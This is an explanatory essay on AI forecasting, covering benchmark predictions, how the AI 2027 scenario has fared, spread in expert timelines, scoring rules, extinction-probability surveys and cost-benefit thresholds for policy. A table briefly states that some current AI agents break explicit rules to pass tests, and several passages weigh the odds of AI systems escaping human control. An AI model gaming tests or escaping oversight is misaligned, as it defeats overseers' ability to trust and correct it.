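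*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress". The survey that Epoch AI analysed is a partial exception. It asked 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest website and its posts on X, what would happen by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
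| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were very accurate for research tasks and mathematics, too low for computer security and too high for software repairs. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had lowered the software scores, because it thought only 5 to 10% of them were faulty. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The forecasters may have overestimated the quality of the test as well as the ability of the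 models.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, while public concern rose much less than they expected. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. The participants were also unusual in that half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They underestimated revenue even though such a group might be expected to overestimate AI's commercial success.

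### How *AI 2027* has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and co-author Eli Lifland wrote in announcing it that they were "highly uncertain". Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timeline was also close to Kokotajlo's midpoint estimate when they began writing.

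A detailed scenario is much less likely to come true in full than any one of its claims. If it makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. It is therefore fairer to check the claims separately.

The authors did this in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which means that two years of events in the scenario would take about three. Their results varied widely:

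- They predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%.
- They predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- They predicted a valuation of $500 billion for the leading company in June 2025. OpenAI was worth that much by October.
- They imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They now think the lead was two months at most.

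The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. When they combined individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. They also found a mistake in a graph published with the scenario. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in one typical run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they had drawn on the graph.

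The descriptive predictions are harder to grade. In the scenario, the world "sees its first glimpse of AI agents" in mid-2025, and advertisements promote assistants that can order a burrito. OpenAI released an agent that July, and its announcement showed the agent booking a trip. The authors marked this prediction as correct, which seems fair, but they admit that some of their descriptions were already true when they published. A commenter on the LessWrong copy adds that nobody can grade claims about whether a model shares human values the way they can grade a benchmark score.

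The authors lengthened their timelines during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some more recent figures are closer to the scenario. One of the graders said in a comment on Second Thoughts that valuation was about on track, though revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

### Warnings, promises and doubts

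Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people) could swing the results. To score such a warning as a forecast, a researcher would need to know which election it meant, how many votes the deepfakes had to change and how likely the forecaster thought this was.

Even a precise forecast would be hard to check. Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes out of two million. A deepfake would have changed the winner if it persuaded just over 5,000 people, or about 0.25% of voters, to switch sides. A normal opinion poll could not detect a shift that small, and counting the fakes or their viewers would not show who changed their minds. The lack of a proven case is evidence against large, obvious effects on elections, but it does not show that deepfakes had no effect.

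Forecasts about AI propaganda have a poor record. Kokotajlo predicted its rise in a 2021 post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, praises the post's accuracy in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but says that this rise did not materialise. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". By contrast, two other developments Kokotajlo predicted came earlier than he expected. He predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

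Enthusiasts have often predicted more than AI achieved. *2025 in AI predictions* collects statements about what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The collection rates this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to assess. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, but none did. One failure doesn't discredit a 60% forecast, since four in ten such forecasts should fail.

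Sceptical forecasts should be tested in the same way. The superforecasters' 2.3% chance of a gold medal was badly wrong. Other sceptical forecasts have been less precise. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called *AI 2027* "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 "Nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype of 2025. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened many specialists, but a defender of the forecast could say it was not scary enough to count. Its prediction that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving" has the same weakness. By contrast, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that no system would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025, which anyone with the list can check.

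Forecasters can also underestimate how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. However, the rating was OpenAI's own judgement, and it does not show that anyone had used a model to make a weapon.

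### Why experts' dates differ so much

Current dates for advanced AI run from the late 2020s to the next century:

| Who | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| AI Digest respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
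| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

(Metaculus is a public forecasting website. The institute's dates, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, assume that general AI arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.)

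Differences in definition explain much of this spread. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, a policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the report, and its human authors checked and revised it.) The researchers surveyed in 2023 put full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires adoption as well as ability, but 69 years is a long time for employers to ignore machines that do every task better, so the respondents were probably not picturing the two events consistently. Changing a question's framing can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

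Forecasts still differ when their definitions are similar. AI Digest's respondents and the researchers surveyed in 2023 considered almost the same event, but their medians were 17 years apart. Some of this gap reflects the later date of the AI Digest survey and the kind of people it attracted. The institute's panel gave a later date than the researchers, even though its definition excludes mainly physical jobs and so should be easier to meet. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote a scenario together but still disagree by several years about when coding will be automated. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

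The forecast dates also change. The researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On Metaculus, the forecast for general AI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, even for a version that includes a robotics test. That implies a date of about 2030, and the July 2026 median for the harder question was more than two years later than that. People should revise forecasts when they learn something new, but a date that can move by 13 years between surveys is a poor basis for a plan.

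### Does short-term accuracy carry over to the long term?

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who forecast most accurately two years ahead did not agree about long-term risks. Agreement among them would have given readers some reason to trust their long-term forecasts. On average, the tournament's experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and its superforecasters gave 1%. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This was a weak test, because the main groups were almost equally accurate and some of the questions had little to do with extinction.

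The AI Digest survey had a similar result: people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much they matter, so the scores may not settle their argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. A later Forecasting Research Institute project searched for short-term questions that might change people's minds.

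Tetlock and colleagues have better evidence about long horizons, though none of it concerns AI. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than other well-informed forecasters did. They also beat the base rate, even though Tetlock and colleagues had calculated it with hindsight. When specialists said that a country was more likely than not to become a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

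Specialists did no better than anyone else at forecasting changes to national borders, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps only when specialists have useful knowledge and get enough feedback to turn it into accurate judgements. AI forecasts may follow a similar pattern. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, which have long records and change fairly regularly, but wrong about algorithms. Public reactions to AI may be even harder to forecast.

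The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Someone who expected almost nothing to change would have been right about most countries. Expecting little change also led superforecasters to dismiss the possibility of AI winning a mathematical gold medal three years before it happened.

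The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists were more accurate over the first 25 years, but this doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' 100-year forecasts, which are nearly the same. Some of that agreement may come from the non-specialists failing to add up the risk over time, which is a common error. If the risk stayed constant, the specialists' 11% chance over 25 years would become about 37% over 100, close to the answer they gave. The non-specialists' 18% would become about 55%, well above their answer of 42%.

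The specialists' better record also depends on there having been no nuclear war. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists did worse than the others because they had given it a lower probability. Similarly, people who give a low probability to an AI catastrophe will have the better record in every year without one, whether their estimate was right or they were lucky.

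## How does each side express what it does not know?

The imaginary hiring software passed 30% of men and 18% of women. Its auditors would report a gap of 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points to account for chance in which applicants were sampled. They would also list other possible explanations for the gap and might describe their own standpoint. A team studying loss of control would be more likely to give a subjective probability, a range or a scenario.

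### Margins of error and rival explanations

A confidence interval reflects only sampling error. With ten times as many applicants, the auditors' interval would shrink to about 11 to 13 points. But if they had misjudged which men and women were equally qualified, the narrower interval would still be centered on the wrong number.

Listing rival explanations helps with this, but researchers rarely say how likely each one is. Galdón-Clavell, for example, could not tell whether the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates had caused the gaps in Barcelona. She is better placed than the city's councillors to guess, but researchers in her field seldom publish a guess such as "60% likely to be the analysts", because they have no count to support it. If the city can afford to investigate only one explanation, the councillors have to guess for themselves which to choose.

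Researchers who do interviews and fieldwork often include a *positionality statement*, which describes their background and their relationship to the people they study. For example, two of the Uber researchers spent days in the office of a drivers' group. Readers who know this can tell the direction of a possible bias, but not whether it changed any of the figures.

### One number for several doubts

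A subjective probability has the opposite weakness. It takes in every doubt the forecaster has, so a reader can't see which doubts matter. Here are two imaginary forecasters who both give a 10% chance of losing control by 2040:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a system able to escape control | 50% | 10% |
| The system tries to escape, if built | 40% | 100% |
| People fail to stop it, if it tries | 50% | 100% |
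| Loss of control | 10% | 10% |

A and B both estimate the risk at 10%, but they disagree sharply about how dangerous such a system would be. If a company built one tomorrow, A's estimate would rise to 20% and B's to 100%.

A probability range such as "between 1% and 25%" might describe either one person's uncertainty or the spread of answers from hundreds of people who each feel fairly sure. Scenarios give no probability, so readers tend to supply their own. Foresight researchers also rarely describe their standpoint, although their estimates depend on personal judgement at least as much as the findings of an interview study do.

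### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events she rates at 20% happen, and so on for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

The *Brier score* also rewards forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 20% averages 0.16. A forecaster who says 80% before every wet day and 5% before every dry day averages 0.01, even though her calibration is worse.

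The score barely separates forecasts of rare events. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.1%. If nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, a tiny difference even though their forecasts differ tenfold. If the catastrophe does happen, they score about 0.980 and 0.998, which are also close.

Many comparable cases would help a researcher test a forecast that an event has a 1% probability. If the cases are independent, the researcher needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, because the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing one event would still not confirm the 1% estimate, because 300 cases would produce at least one 26% of the time even if the true probability were only 0.1%. An engineer can run this kind of test on 300 valves, but researchers can't test a forecast of human extinction this way because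 they have no set of comparable worlds to observe.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation that no forecaster can supply. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

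*Inductive* estimates rely on base rates. Forecasters have tried to draw base rates for extinction caused by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these provides much evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

*Deductive* estimates come from a trusted model. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones, and physics suggests how large an impact would have to be to destroy world agriculture. Some AI forecasters similarly estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison rests on much weaker assumptions than the asteroid estimate does, and that it does not address loss of control.

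That leaves *subjective* estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even after months of discussion, the 75th percentile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' estimates.

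Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it is hard to tell from forecasters' records on other questions which one to trust about unlikely events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the other knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

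These totals depend on the two people forecasting different events, in which case the luck of which events each one gets far outweighs their difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts under either rule, including about 1,000 for events less likely than 1%. The conclusion still holds for extinction, since nobody has 1,000 comparable cases, but for more ordinary rare events the problem is much less hopeless than it would be if a trillion forecasts were needed.

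Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible downward biases aside because, in their view, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to check for bias in only one direction.

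### Which uses of the numbers survive

A reader of the essay commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk is also a forecast, with no better track record.

A broader reply is that every decision implies a probability anyway. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's surveys of AI researchers, says that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance without it is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower.

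This reply is correct, but it doesn't make the available estimates reliable. Suppose the tournament's medians applied to this disaster. Both 0.38% and 3% are above the 0.2% threshold, so the government could adopt the rule without deciding whom to believe. If the rule cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, between the two medians, and the government could not tell from the forecasters' records which to trust. A risk researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter therefore recommends starting with the thresholds for particular decisions and then asking about probabilities.

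Another defence of numbers is that they make disagreement visible. A product manager at Metaculus replied to the essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, and a summary posted with the reply adds that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark to show that people interpret the same number very differently. Her remark is also a good argument for stating the number, because without it her listeners would have misunderstood what she meant by "optimist".

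These estimates therefore have several modest uses. A survey can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Estimates can show where two people disagree, especially if they give one for each step, and repeating the same question can show whether opinion is changing. A government can also act when every credible estimate falls on the same side of a threshold. But the evidence is far too weak to justify multiplying a 10% estimate by the value of all future lives, as if 10% were a measured frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them.

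### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a conditional estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

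| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread or mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10% | Middle half 1–25%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | 75th percentile 1% |
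| Forecasting Research panel | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 10% | Not comparable |

(The middle half for December 2024 comes from Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*)

Smaller polls since then show similar disagreement. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80% and others thought it low. A third group said too little is known to make an estimate, an answer most surveys do not allow.

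*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, about 10% of those emailed, that asked how far they agreed with various statements instead of asking for a probability. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

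Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. When Field gave respondents a short text on AI risk, their views barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the text should have had a larger effect.

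### What a median hides

The median answer in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers change. Across all versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps still 5%.

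A median also does not show how far the other answers are from it. If everyone who answered above 10% had answered 100%, the median would still have been 10%. The actual answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above.

A mean estimate can match none of the possibilities that a person considers realistic. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01%, and otherwise thinks it is 20%, has a mean estimate of about 2%. Bates makes this objection to single figures in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculates that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but says that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

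### Wording and non-response

AI Impacts gave different versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The first version covers every case in the second, so the second cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

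The threshold for "catastrophe" matters even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, from present harms to unprecedented ones, and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe cyberattack could count as one without threatening humanity.

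Survey results also differ when researchers are asked about worry instead of probability. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that these results can all be true, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

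Respondents also often leave the conditions behind their estimates unstated. A respondent may give a low probability of harm because she expects governments to regulate AI, in which case her answer is not evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

People also drop details of a survey question when they repeat its result. In November 2026 a researcher told TVW, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question had also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, but the survey had set no deadline. Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question and got the same figure, in *Large language models put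 existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating published polls. People can copy a familiar figure too, so repeated estimates of 10% are not independent evidence.

Non-response could shift the results in either direction. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. If 51% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance, but only 20% of the others would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%. Some people do stay out because of their views, as Dietterich did after reading the questions.

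AI Impacts has good evidence that this bias was limited in 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered a question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed activists did not produce the result. But this also makes the 5% a weaker forecast, because a median that is the same whether or not people have thought about the subject probably doesn't reflect much knowledge of it. Some respondents may have used "5%" to mean "small".

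Self-selected samples can be far less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, audience members gave an average estimate of 50.5% in answer to a similar question.

### Likelihood and confidence

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People can measure the probabilities under risk, as a casino can, but not under uncertainty, as when a company launches a product unlike any before it. The modern term *deep uncertainty* covers situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

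Some critics conclude that nobody should state a probability in such a situation. Big Technology wrote in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable". Geoffrey Hinton said that month that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in an interview quoted in IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he also thought a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable. His two remarks are compatible if the 10% describes how strongly he expects the event and the first remark describes how little evidence he has.

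Two jars of marbles illustrate the difference. One holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and the other holds 100 red and black marbles in unknown proportions. A person might reasonably give a 50% chance of drawing red from either. If she then draws ten red marbles in a row from each jar, putting each one back before the next draw, she should raise her estimate a great deal for the second jar and keep it at 50% for the first.

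Newspapers often print calculated risks alongside estimates that rely more on judgement. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, report that NASA puts the risk of an asteroid endangering human existence this century at essentially zero, and that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over 100 years. NASA can calculate its figure from observed objects and known physics, whereas Ord's depends much more on his personal judgement.

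The United Nations climate panel uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. The panel generally expects its authors to have fairly strong evidence before they state a likelihood.

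Researchers on both sides of the AI dispute could use such scales. Some of their claims might look like this:

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona's service shortlisted women for full-time jobs less often than men | Very likely | Medium to high |
| The matching platform caused most of that gap | No agreed figure | Low |
| Some current AI agents will break explicit rules to pass a test | Virtually certain | Very high |
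| AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment by 2100 | Estimates from below 1% to above 50% | Very low |

Researchers can be very uncertain about what caused an existing gap yet safely predict how agents will behave next month, so confidence doesn't divide neatly between present and future harms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, describes the strength of the evidence for each risk in prose. It treats slower, steady and much faster progress up to 2030 as all plausible but gives no probabilities. On loss of control, it says that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. On employment, a harm that researchers can already measure, it reports no clear overall effect so far but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers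 in exposed occupations such as writing.

This wording avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, and declining to endorse an extinction probability is reasonable when estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. But a reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means 5% or 50%, or how many experts hold each view. Without fixed scales, readers also cannot easily tell whether new wording in a later edition reflects stronger evidence or just a different choice of words. Numbers would be most useful for the report's short-term questions, such as whether AI will help novices make biological weapons within two years, because forecasters could later check whether they were right.

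## How much evidence is enough to act?

A city council deciding whether to keep the software after reading the hiring audit can't be certain, and neither can a government deciding whether to restrict AI after reading the extinction surveys. How sure they need to be depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner applied this idea to science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis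 *inductive risk*.

Suppose the council thinks there is a 60% chance that its hiring software discriminates against women. Dropping fair software would waste £1 million, and keeping discriminatory software would cost women £4 million in lost wages. The expected losses are equal at a 20% chance of discrimination, because an 80% chance of wasting £1 million and a 20% chance of losing £4 million both come to £800,000. The council's 60% is above that threshold, so it should drop the software. If the two amounts were swapped, the threshold would be 80% and the council should keep the software. Two councillors who agree about the evidence can therefore reasonably vote different ways if they weigh the losses differently.

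Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities, such as the auditors' 60%, and leaving the decisions to others. But Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that scientists already make such judgements when they interpret data. In studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who can't tell whether a slide shows cancer still has to classify it, and the choice raises or lowers the final estimate of danger. A researcher reading the transcripts of AI agents has a similar choice when a message could be either a lie or a mistake.

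Researchers on present and future harms often fear different mistakes. An auditor who wrongly accuses a company may damage its business and her own credibility, so she guards against false alarms. A researcher who studies human extinction worries more about missing a real danger, since nobody could correct that mistake afterwards. Both attitudes are reasonable, but the severity of a harm affects only how much evidence people should demand before acting, not how likely the harm is. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that people who warn about AI often confuse a harm's severity with its likelihood.

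### Weighing the loss against the cost

A simple rule covers many of these decisions. A measure is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm, r is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the measure.

In a Forecasting Research Institute project, forecasters who were worried about AI risk debated it with sceptical forecasters. The worried group gave a median 20% chance of catastrophe, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The table shows how many times the cost of acting the loss from a catastrophe would have to be for each group to act.

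| Chance of the harm | Measure prevents 10% | Measure prevents 1% | Measure prevents 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.12% | about 8,300 | about 83,000 | about 830,000 |

If a measure costs $1 billion and prevents 10% of the harm, the worried group should support it when the loss would be more than $50 billion, and the sceptical group when it would be more than about $8.3 trillion. A severe cyberattack might cause a loss between those two amounts. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause a loss well above both, even if the government valued each life at only $100,000.

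Disagreement about how much of the harm a measure would prevent can matter as much as disagreement about how likely the harm is. For a worried person who thinks the measure would prevent only 0.1% of the harm, the loss must be 5,000 times the measure's cost to justify acting. That is not far from the threshold for a sceptic who thinks it would prevent 10%. Yet in the best-known surveys, researchers estimate how likely the harm is but not how much any particular measure would help.

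### Where the rule breaks down

The expected-value rule gives strange answers when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives by preventing a catastrophe. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, so under the rule it would take priority over a hospital that was certain to save 9,000. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, and at one in a quadrillion the grant's expected value would be only 10 lives. Nor can anyone rule out an equally small chance that the grant would cause the catastrophe.

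Small risks can add up if decision-makers ignore all probabilities below a fixed cut-off, as some philosophers would. A government that ignored any risk below one in a million could make 10,000 decisions that each carried a one-in-two-million chance of disaster, and so run a total risk of about 0.5%.

Most published estimates of AI risk are larger than this. Even the sceptical group's 0.12% is about one in 830. But the decision to fund a single grant or pass a single law depends on the chance that it would prevent the harm, and that chance may be tiny.

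Putting a monetary value on extinction can justify impossible spending even when the probability isn't tiny. Suppose each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a little less than American regulators assume. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 20% should then pay up to $1,600 trillion for a measure that cuts that risk by a tenth. That is more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Regulators base their figure on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Adding it up across everyone alive makes no sense, because humanity can't spend more than it has.

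People also disagree about what to count in L, which is far larger if it includes future generations as well as people alive today. The rule ignores who gains and who loses, so a measure that saved a company £11,000 by costing ten poor workers £1,000 each would pass. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real objection to extinction warnings is to their framing, because the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. A better estimate of p would not answer that objection.

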